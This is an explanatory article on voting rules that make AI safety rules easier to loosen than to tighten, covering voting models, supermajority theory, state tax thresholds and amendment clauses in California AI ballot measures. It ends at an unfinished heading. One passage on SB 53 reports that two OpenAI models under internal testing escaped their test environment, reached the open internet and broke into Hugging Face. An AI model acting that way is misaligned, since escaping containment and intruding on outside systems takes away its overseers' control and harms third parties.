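# Asymmetric voting thresholds that make AI rules easier to loosen than to tighten

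## How rules are changed, and what makes a threshold unequal

An asymmetric voting threshold requires more support to change a rule in one direction than in the other. For example, a seven-member commission with power over the most capable AI systems might have a founding law that lets four members relax or repeal a safety rule but requires five to make it stricter. Many bodies require more than a bare majority to act, but it is odd to require it only for stricter rules. Four members who find a testing requirement too heavy can drop it at the next meeting, while four who find it too light need a fifth vote to strengthen it, even if their evidence is just as good. If the four who dropped the requirement come to regret it, they cannot restore it without a fifth vote.

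To tighten a rule is to make it stricter, and to loosen it is to relax or repeal it. The status quo is the rule that stays in force if nobody decides anything, and it may be no rule at all. A simple majority is more than half the votes, or at least four of seven. A supermajority is a required share set above one half, such as three-fifths, two-thirds or the commission's five of seven. The effect of a threshold also depends on what the share is measured against. If the commission counts all seven seats and two of them are empty, all five remaining members must agree to reach five votes.

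### The routes

Many binding rules start as statutes, which are laws passed by a legislature. A US federal bill normally needs a majority in each chamber of Congress and the president's signature, whether it creates a law or repeals one. A simple majority of the Senate can pass a bill, but on most bills 60 of the 100 senators must first agree to end debate, so 41 can keep a bill from reaching a vote (Brookings, *What is the Senate filibuster*, 2019). The 60-vote rule doesn't apply to nominations, or to certain bills on taxes and benefit spending that go through a procedure called budget reconciliation. States also pass statutes. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) covers one that the governor signed in September 2026 after hard bargaining with AI companies. The law requires chatbot providers to verify ages, offer crisis support and report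 incidents.

Legislatures rarely settle every detail, and they often leave the rest to an agency, which may act only within the authority that a statute gives it. Under the federal process described in the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments (usually for 30 to 60 days) and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. The final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 if its economic effects are large. The agency must base its decision on the evidence and arguments in its record, not on how many comments favor each side. If it has good cause, such as an immediate threat to public health, it may skip the proposal stage.

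Federal agencies go through the same steps to drop a safeguard as to add one, because the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs the process, defines "rule making" as formulating, amending or repealing a rule (National Archives). State agencies have their own procedures. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom turned to the agency route on September 18, 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher bill.

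In about half of the US states, voters can also make law by ballot initiative. Supporters collect signatures (546,651 for a California statute in 2026, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*), and a simple majority of the votes cast adopts the measure. According to Counsel Stack's *California Constitution*, the legislature may amend or repeal an initiative only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative permits otherwise. Drafters often let the legislature make changes without a new popular vote, on certain conditions. Ballotpedia reports that a chatbot measure backed by OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media allowed changes "consistent with the law" if two-thirds of the legislature approved and the governor signed. Lawyers use the term entrenchment for making a rule harder for later majorities to change than it was to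 adopt.

Constitutions outrank statutes and are harder to amend. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an article in the *California Law Review*, gives the US requirement as two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which now means 38 of 50. Every amendment must meet the same requirement, including the 1919 amendment that banned the making and sale of alcohol and the 1933 amendment that lifted the ban.

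The usual threshold for a treaty is consent, since a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Some treaties also set up a body of members that updates technical rules by vote. Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider this choice for AI in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They imagine chips with a tamper-resistant processor that enforces rules states have agreed on, and ask who should sign a change to those rules. If every one of a few major powers must sign, the power least concerned about risk determines how strict the rules are for all of them. Alternatively, *k* votes out of *n* could suffice. A state then has a veto only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes, and Aarne and Petrie expect any major state to bargain for that many.

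### One bar for every change, or a higher bar in one direction

A supermajority requirement protects the status quo and does not by itself favor strict or lax rules. If the commission needed five votes for any change, three members could block an attempt to loosen a rule or to tighten one. The Senate's 60-vote threshold works this way, as does the requirement that three-quarters of the states ratify a constitutional amendment.

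An asymmetric threshold requires a different number of votes to tighten a rule than to loosen it. If a seven-member body needs five votes to tighten a rule and four to loosen it, three members can block a tightening, but it takes four to block a loosening. This is true whether the current rule is strict or lax.

One way to tell which of two unequal thresholds is unusual is to compare them with what Barber (2016) calls an institution's default rules, the procedure it uses for most of its decisions. In *Why entrench?*, Barber argues that any departure from these rules needs an explanation, and has in mind departures that make law harder to change. In *Entrenching and Undercutting*, a comment on Barber's article, Perry (2015) points out that an institution can also make some changes easier than its default, which Perry calls undercutting.

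The commission's thresholds could have come about in two ways, and each would need a different explanation. If four votes is its normal requirement, someone has raised the threshold for tightening and should explain why. If all its other decisions take five votes, someone has lowered the threshold for loosening and should explain why removing a safeguard should be easier than, say, approving the budget.

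Unlike equal thresholds, unequal ones require someone to decide whether each proposal loosens or tightens the rules. A single proposal might double the amount of computing power at which a developer must register with the commission and also halve the deadline for reporting accidents. Large developers would face a stricter rule, and some smaller ones would face none. The chair, the commission's lawyer or eventually a court would have to decide whether the proposal needs four votes or five, and anyone who wants the lower number has a reason to pressure whoever decides. The Senate has a similar problem. Its Byrd Rule limits reconciliation bills to provisions that affect the budget, and the chamber's nonpartisan parliamentarian advises on what qualifies. Brookings notes that some senators have proposed weakening the restriction by targeting the parliamentarian, and that past advice on it has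 affected who got the job.

A threshold's effect also depends on who can change it. A formal amendment to the Senate's 60-vote rule faces an even higher bar, because ending debate on it takes two-thirds of the senators voting. But in 2013 and 2017, a simple majority lowered the threshold for nominations by setting a new precedent. Similarly, if four commissioners could rewrite the commission's voting procedure, they could remove the five-vote requirement and then act with four votes.

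### Four ways to make the directions unequal

The most visible way to make rules easier to loosen than to tighten is to require more votes for tightening. There are three other ways, and any of them can affect a body that decides everything by simple majority.

1. Unequal votes. Since 1996 Oregon has required three-fifths of each house of its legislature for a bill that raises revenue, while a bill that cuts taxes passes by simple majority.
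2. A legal test that only restrictions must pass. A law might allow limits on the use of computers only where the government can show that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and set no test at all for lifting them.
3. Expiry by default. A licensing rule might lapse after five years unless the legislature votes to renew it, so that its opponents win if nothing happens.
4. A faster or higher-ranking route for one direction. A legislature might be able to cancel, in one fast-track vote, a restriction that took an agency a year to write.

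Each of these can also work in favor of strictness. Expiry is the clearest case, because its effect depends on what happens after the rules lapse. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each set of rules on a chip has a limited lifetime, perhaps three months, and the chip locks down when it runs out. Inaction therefore ends a permission rather than a restriction. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state could abuse this by refusing to sign anything, which would disable everyone's hardware, so they suggest letting a majority of the signatories extend the current rules.

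An amendment rule can also favor one direction without mentioning tightening or loosening. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.4* contains the amendment clause of a California voter measure. Two-thirds of each house of the legislature may amend the measure "to further its purposes", but any other change has to go back to the voters. The measure limited how much of an injured person's losses a single defendant can owe, so the clause makes it easier to reduce liability than to increase it. In a measure meant to restrict an industry, the same clause would make tightening easier than loosening.

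### Inequality that nobody wrote down

Equal rules can produce unequal results. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through legal rules about how to change the law, from functional entrenchment, which gets the same result by other means. Their example is Social Security, the US public pension program, which no special vote protects. It created a large group of people who depend on it and will defend it, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended. They also imagine a coalition that wants its climate policy to outlast its time in power. It sets up a market in emissions permits because companies that hold valuable permits will lobby to keep the market.

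The same process can work in both directions for AI rules. A company that has built its products around a permissive rule has a reason to defend it, and so does an auditing firm whose income depends on a strict one. Procedure can also favor one side. The Senate's 60-vote requirement is the same for adopting a law and for repealing it, but on a subject where Congress has never legislated there is nothing to repeal, so the requirement hinders only the people who want a law.

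Aarne and Petrie describe a case that doesn't involve voting. If chip owners can decline updates to the rules on their chips, they will install only the updates that give them more options. The rules actually running on the chips could then only get looser, even if changes were voted on under a procedure that treats loosening and tightening alike.

Levinson and Sachs acknowledge that if every lasting political advantage counts as entrenchment, the concept no longer has clear limits and starts to describe ordinary politics. It therefore seems best to reserve the term "asymmetric threshold" for written requirements. Practical inequality also exists, but each instance needs its own evidence from outside the statute.

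### Why the starting level matters

A loosening ratchet is a design that makes a rule easier to relax than to tighten. Its effect depends on how strict the first rule was. It does most of its damage when that rule was lax, because the missing protection is then hard to add. If the first rule was very strict, the ratchet lets a regulator relax it as evidence of safety comes in.

Aarne and Petrie consider the extreme version, chips whose rules can only become more permissive. Buyers of such chips would not have to fear abusive new restrictions. But Aarne and Petrie reject the design for many cases, because it would be better to start with permissive rules and add restrictions if new evidence confirmed a particular risk. They think it might work after a major accident that convinced governments the danger was real but left its extent unclear. The first rules might then ban every computation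 above a moderate size, and later updates would add exceptions for kinds of work that had proved safe. Even then, better algorithms could eventually make computations below the limit dangerous, and the rules could not be tightened to cover them.

California's SB 53 is a recent example of how quickly a starting level can go out of date. The law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety practices and report serious incidents. The following July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that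 the incident fell short of the law's reporting threshold. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for amendments that would extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The legislature can make those amendments with an ordinary bill.

In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma for lawmakers. Acting early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some error is likely either way, so a good deal depends on how hard it is to correct. Assessing any asymmetric threshold therefore means asking what happens when someone discovers a hazard that the rule's drafters did not foresee: how many people must agree to a response, what they must prove, how long it takes them, and which rule applies in the meantime.

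## What unequal thresholds do to a rule over time

The number of people who must agree to a response depends partly on what the members want and how strict the rule already is. A small voting model makes this exact. Suppose a commission has *n* members and the strictness of its rule is a number, which might represent how thoroughly a developer must test a system before release. Each member has a preferred strictness and votes for any change that moves the rule closer to it and against any change that moves the rule further away. Tightening takes *t* votes, loosening takes *l* votes, and the rule moves one point at a time. If a proposal falls short, the rule stays as it is.

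### Where the rule can move and where it stops

A member votes to tighten only if they want a stricter rule than the present one, and a tightening needs at least *t* votes. The rule can therefore be tightened only while it is laxer than the *t*-th strictest preference among members. Similarly, a loosening needs at least *l* members who want a laxer rule, so the rule can be loosened only while it is stricter than the *l*-th laxest preference.

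Suppose seven members prefer strictness levels 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If tightening takes five votes, the rule can rise only while it is below 4, because the five strictest members prefer levels 4 through 8. If loosening takes four votes, the rule can fall only while it is above 5, because the four most lenient members prefer levels 2 through 5. From 4 to 5, neither side has enough votes to change the rule. At 4, for example, four members want a stricter rule, one short of the five needed, and only two want a laxer one.

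Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval, a term from the theory of US lawmaking that Krehbiel set out in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). Krehbiel argues that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a presidential veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. In the version taught on MIT OpenCourseWare, the median legislator proposes a bill or accepts the status quo, and the legislator whose vote completes the three-fifths needed to end debate decides whether to allow the bill. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress may try to override a veto. According to the notes on the book at adambrown.info, a new government quickly moves policies that lie outside the interval into it, and then has fewer and fewer left that it can change.

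George Tsebelis, another political scientist, uses the term "veto player" for anyone who can stop a change from the status quo. No member of the seven-member commission is a veto player alone, but a large enough group can act as one.

Outside legislatures, gridlock of this kind might explain why central bank committees most often leave interest rates unchanged. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2007), in *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee*, reproduce this pattern with a model in which members disagree and care about the future, so their decisions stay near the rate they last agreed on.

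If four votes can move the rule in either direction, both counts end at the member who prefers 5. The interval shrinks to that point, and the rule moves to 5 wherever it starts. This is an instance of a theorem that Duncan Black published in 1948. Vlek writes in *Duncan Black* that a committee deciding by simple majority adopts the median voter's favorite point if every voter has one favorite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

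### A brief change of opinion with a lasting effect

The commission's rule stands at 5 when a run of good news about safety lowers every member's preference by one point, to 1 through 7. The rule falls to 4 under equal majorities. It also falls to 4 when tightening takes five votes and loosening takes four, because the fourth-lowest preference is now 4.

Then the good news turns out to be mistaken, and everyone returns to their original view. Under equal majorities the rule goes back to 5, but under the unequal thresholds it stays at 4, one point laxer than at the start, because only the four members who prefer 5, 6, 7 and 8 want to raise it.

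Bad news of the same size doesn't have the opposite effect. If the rule starts at 5 again and every preference rises by one point, to 3 through 9, equal majorities move the rule to 6. Under the unequal thresholds it stays at 5, because the member with the fifth-highest preference is content with 5.

The loss in the first case can be reversed. The rule can return to 5 if the fifth-strictest member comes to want 5, but that requires everyone's preferences to rise one point above where they started. The members would have to be more worried than they were when they first chose 5.

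If four of seven members can loosen a rule but five must agree to tighten it, the rule cannot stay for long above the level the median member prefers. It can stay below that level by as much as the gap between the preferences of the median member and the next most lenient one. As long as opinions swing by less than this gap, a rule that starts at the median member's preference ends up at the lowest level the median member has wanted at any time, and stays there.

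The damage therefore depends on disagreement among the members as well as on the number of votes required. If the members prefer 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 7 and 8, the fifth-highest preference equals the fourth-lowest, so requiring a fifth vote changes nothing. In a closely divided commission, the extra vote can matter a lot.

Under a loosening ratchet with the original preferences, a rule that starts at 8 falls to 5, because four members can cut it at every step. A rule that starts at 1 rises only to 4. In this commission, a strict start therefore leaves the rule one point stricter, but only until opinion next shifts toward looser rules.

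### The level effect and the history effect

Unequal thresholds can shift a rule's usual level, and they can make that level depend on past opinions as well as present ones. The sum of the two thresholds determines whether the second effect occurs.

If *t* + *l* = *n* + 1, the two counts end at the same member, and the rule follows that member's preference without delay. In a seven-member body, this happens with simple majorities (4 + 4 = 8) and also with five votes to tighten and three to loosen. In the second case, the member who prefers 4 controls the rule, so it is always one point laxer than the median member wants. The unequal thresholds lower the rule's level, but it still rises and falls with opinion, and a temporary dip has no lasting effect.

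If *t* + *l* is larger than *n* + 1, the counts end at different members, and the gridlock interval between them produces the history effect. In a body of seven, five votes to tighten and four to loosen add up to nine, one more than *n* + 1, so the interval runs between two neighbors in the line. In a body of 100 members with 60 votes to tighten and 51 to loosen, it runs from the 41st most lenient member to the 51st.

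Requiring the same supermajority to loosen or tighten a rule also creates a history effect, but it delays changes in both directions. The table shows how a rule changes under four pairs of thresholds, given the same series of opinions. Each rule starts at 5, except the one that three members can loosen, which goes to 4 at once.

| Members' preferences | 4 to tighten, 4 to loosen | 5 to tighten, 4 to loosen | 5 to tighten, 3 to loosen | 5 to tighten, 5 to loosen |
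|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 to 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 to 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 to 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 to 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 to 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

With five votes required in both directions, the dip has no effect, and the later period of serious worry leaves the rule a point stricter than it started. With five to tighten and four to loosen, the dip leaves the rule a point laxer, and the worry only brings it back to 5. The unequal thresholds act as a ratchet because, once opinions return to where they started, the rule can be laxer than 5 but not stricter.

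To make tightening harder than loosening without creating a ratchet, a drafter would have to let a minority loosen the rule, as in the column with three votes. Few drafters would propose that openly. If loosening needs a simple majority and tightening needs more, the two thresholds add up to more than *n* + 1, and a history effect follows whenever the members around the middle disagree.

The remaining possibility is that *t* + *l* is *n* or less. Suppose there are seven members, and three votes are enough to tighten the rule and four to loosen it. If the rule is at 5, the members who prefer 6, 7 and 8 can tighten it to 6, and the members who prefer 2, 3, 4 and 5 can then loosen it back to 5. Each side can undo the other's change at every meeting, so the rule at any time depends on which side acted last.

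### May's theorem and the neutrality condition

The case for simple majority has a classic mathematical form, which the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. May, in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considers a group choosing between two options and shows that only one procedure meets four conditions. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, lists them:

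- Decisiveness: every possible combination of votes gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- Equality: only the number of votes on each side matters, not who cast them.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or winning and one voter moves toward it, it wins.

The proof starts by supposing that the votes are evenly split and the procedure picks option A. If every voter switches sides, neutrality requires option B to win. But the split is still even, and equality means that only the counts matter, so A must win again. This is a contradiction, so an even split must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for A then breaks the tie in A's favor, and further votes for A can't reverse the result. By neutrality, the same holds for B.

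If we drop any one condition, other procedures satisfy the rest. Hansen's examples include a majority vote in which one member's vote counts twice, which violates only equality, and a two-thirds requirement for one of the options, which violates only neutrality. A unanimity requirement, with a tie whenever the voters are split, violates only positive responsiveness.

Unequal thresholds for tightening and loosening break neutrality in the same way as the two-thirds requirement. If the commission votes four to three for a stricter rule, the rule stays as it is. If every member switched sides, the four-to-three vote for a laxer rule would change it. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* gives a similar example, a three-fifths requirement for new spending, under which a bare majority can block the spending but can't approve it.

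Requiring the same supermajority to tighten or loosen a rule still favors keeping the rule as it is. In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) object that ordinary supermajority rules let one option, usually the status quo, win by default with much less support than its rivals need. They quote the political philosopher Brian Barry's complaint that the status quo often couldn't get the required majority either. They propose requiring the same supermajority for every option, including the status quo, and treating the question as undecided if none reaches it.

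Goodin and List also prove that no procedure can at once treat the options alike, give a minority a veto, and always decide a question when one side has more votes. Simple majority gives the minority no veto. A supermajority with a default does not treat the options alike, and their own proposal can leave questions undecided.

An undecided result on a safety rule is awkward because some policy must apply to developers in the meantime. Goodin and List acknowledge this problem, quoting the political scientist Douglas Rae, who argued that failing to decide means either tacit permission or the continuation of whatever mandate, prohibition or permission is already in place. They propose sending the question to a different decision-maker. In a federation, the states would decide matters on which the central government can't reach the required majority.

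May's theorem shows what a body gives up when it leaves simple majority, but it doesn't show that neutrality is always worth having. Criminal courts deliberately make conviction harder than acquittal, and most people think they should. Goodin and List accept such cases but say that whoever wants the options treated differently must justify it, much as Barber does for departures from an institution's default rules. The theorem also covers only two options. Hansen notes that with three or more, other methods, including plurality voting, also satisfy the conditions. This limit matters less when the options are levels on a single scale of strictness, because Black's result identifies one level that beats every other in a simple majority vote.

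### Being outvoted and reaching agreement

A different tradition starts from the costs a voting rule imposes on the people who live under it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), whose central argument is in the chapter Econlib publishes as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which future decisions will go their way, and ask how many members' agreement that person would want the rule to require.

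Requiring more votes lowers the cost of being outvoted, which Buchanan and Tullock call the external cost. This cost reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody can then act against a member who objects. But the cost of reaching agreement rises with the number of votes required, and steeply near unanimity. When any four of seven votes will do, a member who demands too much can be replaced by another. When all seven must agree, no member can be replaced, so each can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock count agreements that never happen as part of the cost of reaching agreement. The best rule minimizes the total of the two costs.

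Some invented numbers show how this works for seven members. Suppose the expected loss from being outvoted is 16 if three votes are required, 9 for four, 4 for five and 1 for six. The burden of reaching agreement is 2, 5, 11 and 20 for the same thresholds. The totals are 18, 14, 15 and 21, so four votes is best. If the loss from being outvoted doubles and the burden of reaching agreement stays the same, the totals become 34, 23, 19 and 22, and five votes is best.

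This is one way unequal thresholds can arise. If being outvoted on a tightening harms people twice as much as being outvoted on a loosening, and reaching agreement takes the same effort in both cases, the calculation gives five votes to tighten and four to loosen. If wrongly relaxing a rule does more harm, loosening should need more votes than tightening. A fuller treatment would also have to weigh how likely each mistake is.

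Buchanan and Tullock favor different voting rules for different kinds of decisions. They expect people to demand near-unanimity for decisions that restrict established human or property rights, and an opponent of AI rules could cite them for that. But in their practical example, zoning, near-unanimity protects the people who benefit from a restriction. An owner who wants to use land in a way the ordinance doesn't allow may need the consent of nearly all the neighbors, which makes the restriction harder to lift. Their argument depends on who holds an established right, and people can disagree about whether a developer's freedom to release a system or the public's existing protection from it comes first.

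Unanimity also has a limit, as their own example of a factory with a smoking chimney shows. If government action requires everyone's consent, the neighbors can't outvote the factory owner, but the smoke can still dirty their laundry. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) describes a trade-off between two risks. An easy rule makes it more likely that others will take decisions one dislikes, while a demanding rule makes it more likely that opponents will block decisions one favors. It adds that Buchanan didn't expect people to choose unanimity for everyday political decisions.

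### What the model leaves out

The voting model assumes small steps, sincere votes and one issue at a time, and real commissions depart from all three.

The size of the steps can affect where the rule stops. Suppose the rule is at 2, the members have their original preferences, and tightening takes five votes. If the rule moves a point at a time, it stops at 4. But a single jump from 2 to 5 passes with five votes, because the member who prefers 4 would rather have 5 than 2, since 5 is closer. Once the rule is inside the gridlock interval, though, no proposal of any size can move it. At 4, every member who prefers 4 or less opposes every increase, which leaves only four votes.

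Whoever controls the agenda can use this. A chair who prefers 5 would propose the jump, and one who prefers 4 would propose a smaller step or nothing. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) presents a model in which the agenda setter has dictatorial power over a majority if they can tailor each proposal to the current default and can always find some change that both they and a majority prefer. On a single scale of strictness with no side deals, no such change exists once the rule is at the median member's preferred level, which protects that member. The protection weakens when the agenda setter can link unrelated issues or attach spending that particular members want.

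Package deals can also help the side that needs more votes. The four members who want to tighten a testing rule might win a fifth by supporting that member's proposal on something else, perhaps simpler paperwork for small firms. If no one else is available, the fifth member can ask for a lot in return, which is the holdout problem that Buchanan and Tullock describe. The members who want to loosen the rule need one vote fewer, so they will usually have to concede less.

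Members may also look ahead. In the example of the mistaken good news, the loosening passes because the member who normally prefers 5 temporarily prefers 4 and supplies the fourth vote. If that member expects to change their mind back, they might refuse, preferring a rule that is a point too strict for a short time to one that is a point too lax for years. So a loosening ratchet can make careful members slower to loosen and readier to try a precaution that four votes could later remove.

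Members with a lasting preference for laxer rules have the opposite incentive, to loosen a rule whenever they briefly can. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) analyzes a legislature in which today's policy becomes tomorrow's status quo. Its members' votes are more polarized than their current opinions. The effect is larger when the institution requires more consensus and when the policy environment is more changeable. Higher thresholds may therefore cause some of the disagreement that makes them hard to meet.

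The example also moved everyone's opinion by the same amount, which news rarely does. Suppose a warning convinces only the four strictest members, who raise their preferences by two points. The preferences are now 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Under equal majorities the rule goes from 5 to 7. If tightening takes five votes, the rule stays at 5, and any level between 4 and 7 would also stay unchanged. A tightening passes only if the evidence persuades the third most lenient member, whereas a loosening needs only the median member. The model takes as given how likely a warning is to persuade that many people.

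The model holds the thresholds fixed, but members may be able to vote to change those too. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative would beat it in a vote held under the rule itself, and they find situations in which no such rule exists. In the seven-member commission, the four members who want to move the rule from 4 to 5 would also like to lower the number of votes needed to tighten it, but if changing the voting procedure also takes five votes, they can't do that either.

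## Supermajority votes in legislatures and on regulatory boards

US states have used one kind of unequal voting threshold for decades. More than a dozen require a legislative supermajority to raise taxes but only a simple majority to cut them. Taxes are easier to study than safety rules because they are measured in dollars and states keep comparable accounts.

### Taxes that are easier to cut than to raise

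California voters adopted Proposition 13 in June 1978, after rising house prices had pushed up property tax bills. It capped the property tax at 1 percent of a home's assessed value, limited how fast that value could grow, and required a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature to raise state taxes. A tax increase therefore needs 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members, so 14 senators can block one that the other 26 support. A tax cut needs only 21 senators and 41 Assembly members.

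Winning the last few votes for a supermajority can be expensive. In 2017 the California legislature raised the fuel tax to pay for road repairs, with exactly the 27 Senate votes and 54 Assembly votes it needed. Anthony Cannella, the only Republican who voted for it, had secured $400 million for a rail extension in the Central Valley. Buchanan and Tullock expected this kind of concession wherever a group can't easily replace a reluctant member.

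Supporters of higher taxes have also bypassed the legislature. California's voters can raise taxes by initiative with a simple majority, and in 2012 they passed Proposition 30, which increased the sales tax and the income tax on high earners. California's top income tax rate is the highest of any state. A high threshold for one way of changing a rule may have little effect if there is another way to change it.

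Oklahoma went further with State Question 640, which voters approved in 1992. It requires three-quarters of each house to pass a bill that raises revenue, unless lawmakers send the bill to the voters, who can approve it by simple majority. Lawmakers sent voters a tobacco tax in 2004, but for 26 years they never raised a tax by their own vote. Cuts still needed only a simple majority, and the top income tax rate fell from 7 percent in the 1990s to 5 percent in 2016.

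By 2017 the state was short of money, and its teachers were among the worst paid in the country. That November, 71 of the 101 House members voted for a package that included higher taxes on cigarettes and fuel, five votes short of the three-quarters it needed. The following March, with teachers preparing to walk out, 79 representatives and 36 senators, exactly three-quarters of the Senate, passed higher taxes on cigarettes, fuel, and oil and gas production to pay for a teacher raise. The package also included a $5-a-night tax on hotel rooms. Lawmakers needed only a simple majority to repeal that tax, and they did so within weeks.

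Oklahoma's courts have had to decide which bills the rule covers. In August 2017 the state supreme court struck down a $1.50-a-pack "fee" on cigarettes that lawmakers had passed with less than a three-quarters vote, because its real purpose was to raise revenue. The same month, the court upheld a law that ended part of a sales tax exemption for vehicles. Buyers paid more under that law too, but the court reasoned that removing an exemption does not levy a new tax, so the law did not need a three-quarters vote.

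These histories show that the rule stopped particular bills, but not how much it lowers taxes. A simple comparison of states can't show that either. If voters who dislike taxes adopt such rules, their states would have had low taxes anyway, and the comparison exaggerates the effect. The comparison could also understate the effect if voters adopt the rule because they distrust a legislature that likes to spend, since the states with the rule would then be those where taxes would otherwise have been highest.

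Knight (2000), in *Supermajority Voting Requirements for Tax Increases*, uses data on the states over many years to separate the effect of these requirements from the effect of attitudes toward taxes. Comparing each state with itself over time removes differences between states that stay constant, such as a long-standing dislike of taxes, but it doesn't account for attitudes that shifted at about the time a state adopted its rule. Knight therefore also uses differences in how easily states can amend their constitutions, since a supermajority rule is more likely to pass where amendment is easy. If ease of amendment affects taxes only in this way, the difference in taxes associated with it must come from the rules. Knight concludes that the requirements significantly reduced taxes.

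That last assumption is open to doubt. Voters who can easily amend their state's constitution can also use amendments to cap property taxes or limit spending. Proposition 13 both capped property taxes and imposed the two-thirds vote, so its effect on California's revenue comes from both. Few states have adopted or dropped a supermajority rule, which also makes any estimate of the size of the effect fragile. The direction of Knight's result matches the voting model's prediction and fits Oklahoma's record, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

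### Initiatives that limit their own amendment

A voter initiative can set its own threshold for later changes. Proposition 22, which Californians passed in 2020, exempted ride-hailing and delivery companies from a law that would have required them to treat drivers as employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million on the campaign, according to CalMatters. The legislature may amend the measure only by a seven-eighths vote of each house and only in ways that further its purpose, and any other change needs voter approval.

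Amending California's Proposition 22 takes a seven-eighths vote in each house, or 35 senators and 70 Assembly members, so six senators can block an amendment even if it fits the measure's purpose. Legislators could not use this process to put drivers back under the rule, because amendments must further the measure's purpose, which was to exempt companies from that rule. To tighten the law, they would have to win a statewide vote against opponents who had already spent $200 million to win the last one.

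The drafters also tried to define in advance which laws would count as amendments, including any that let an organization bargain on behalf of drivers. A state appeals court struck down that part in 2023, holding that it intruded on the powers of the courts and the legislature. Two years later the legislature passed an ordinary bill allowing ride-hailing drivers to unionize, after Uber and Lyft agreed not to fight it in exchange for lower insurance requirements. The seven-eighths clause still protects the core of the measure, but it covers less than its drafters intended.

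### The amendment clauses in California's AI measures

Campaigners filed five AI initiatives in California in late 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. Four texts, one of them a later merger of two of the five, handle amendment differently.

Common Sense Media filed the measure's text in October, shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed a chatbot bill the group had sponsored. The California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025) summarizes the main provisions. Under the measure, companies could not distribute AI products that posed an "unacceptable risk" to children, including certain companion chatbots, which simulate humanlike relationships. The legislature could amend the measure by simple majority with the governor's signature, and Ballotpedia's summary lists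 no other condition.

OpenAI's text, *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025), followed on December 5. It restated SB 243, a chatbot law the legislature had passed that year. SB 243 requires companies to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, to remind them every three hours to take a break, and to have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide. The initiative would have left these duties as they were. Its most important change would have been to require a two-thirds vote of each house, instead of a simple majority, to amend them. Every amendment would also have had to be "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure".

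The two sponsors merged their campaigns in January 2026. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026), filed by the law firm that had submitted OpenAI's text, contains many duties that SB 243 lacks. It would require companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits. But its amendment clause is word for word the one OpenAI filed in December, so Common Sense Media had given up a simple-majority threshold for amendments and accepted two-thirds.

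Alexander Oldham, a resident of Point Richmond, filed a much broader measure that would create a seven-member state commission with power over the most capable AI systems. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) would allow two-thirds of each house to amend it to further its purposes. Amendments that narrow its coverage, weaken enforcement, reduce the commission's authority or limit what companies must do to mitigate harm would take effect only if voters approved them.

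| Law or measure | To strengthen it | To weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, an ordinary statute | Simple majority and governor | Simple majority and governor |
| Common Sense Media's first text | Simple majority and governor | Simple majority and governor |
| OpenAI's first text | Two-thirds and governor, if it furthers the purposes | Voters |
| Merged measure | Two-thirds and governor, if it furthers the purposes | Voters |
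| Oldham's measure | Two-thirds, if it furthers the purposes | Voters, for listed kinds of weakening |
| Proposition 22 | Voters | Seven-eighths, if it furthers the purpose |

In the last row, strengthening means putting more duties on the companies. The table simplifies here, because the merged text never mentions strengthening or weakening. The difference comes from the text's purposes. One purpose is to require independent audits, so two-thirds of the legislature could presumably make the audits more frequent but could not abolish them. A change that relaxed one detail to make the whole work better might still further the purposes.

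Oldham's list is less open to dispute, although a bill that raised fines while exempting more companies would still be hard to classify. The amendment clause also matters less there than in the merged text, because the commission would set the most important definitions by regulation and review them every year. It would also have to review its regulations when evidence suggested that they missed dangerous systems or covered harmless ones. Some of the definitions could also change through an emergency procedure.

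### Would the merged measure have frozen the rules?

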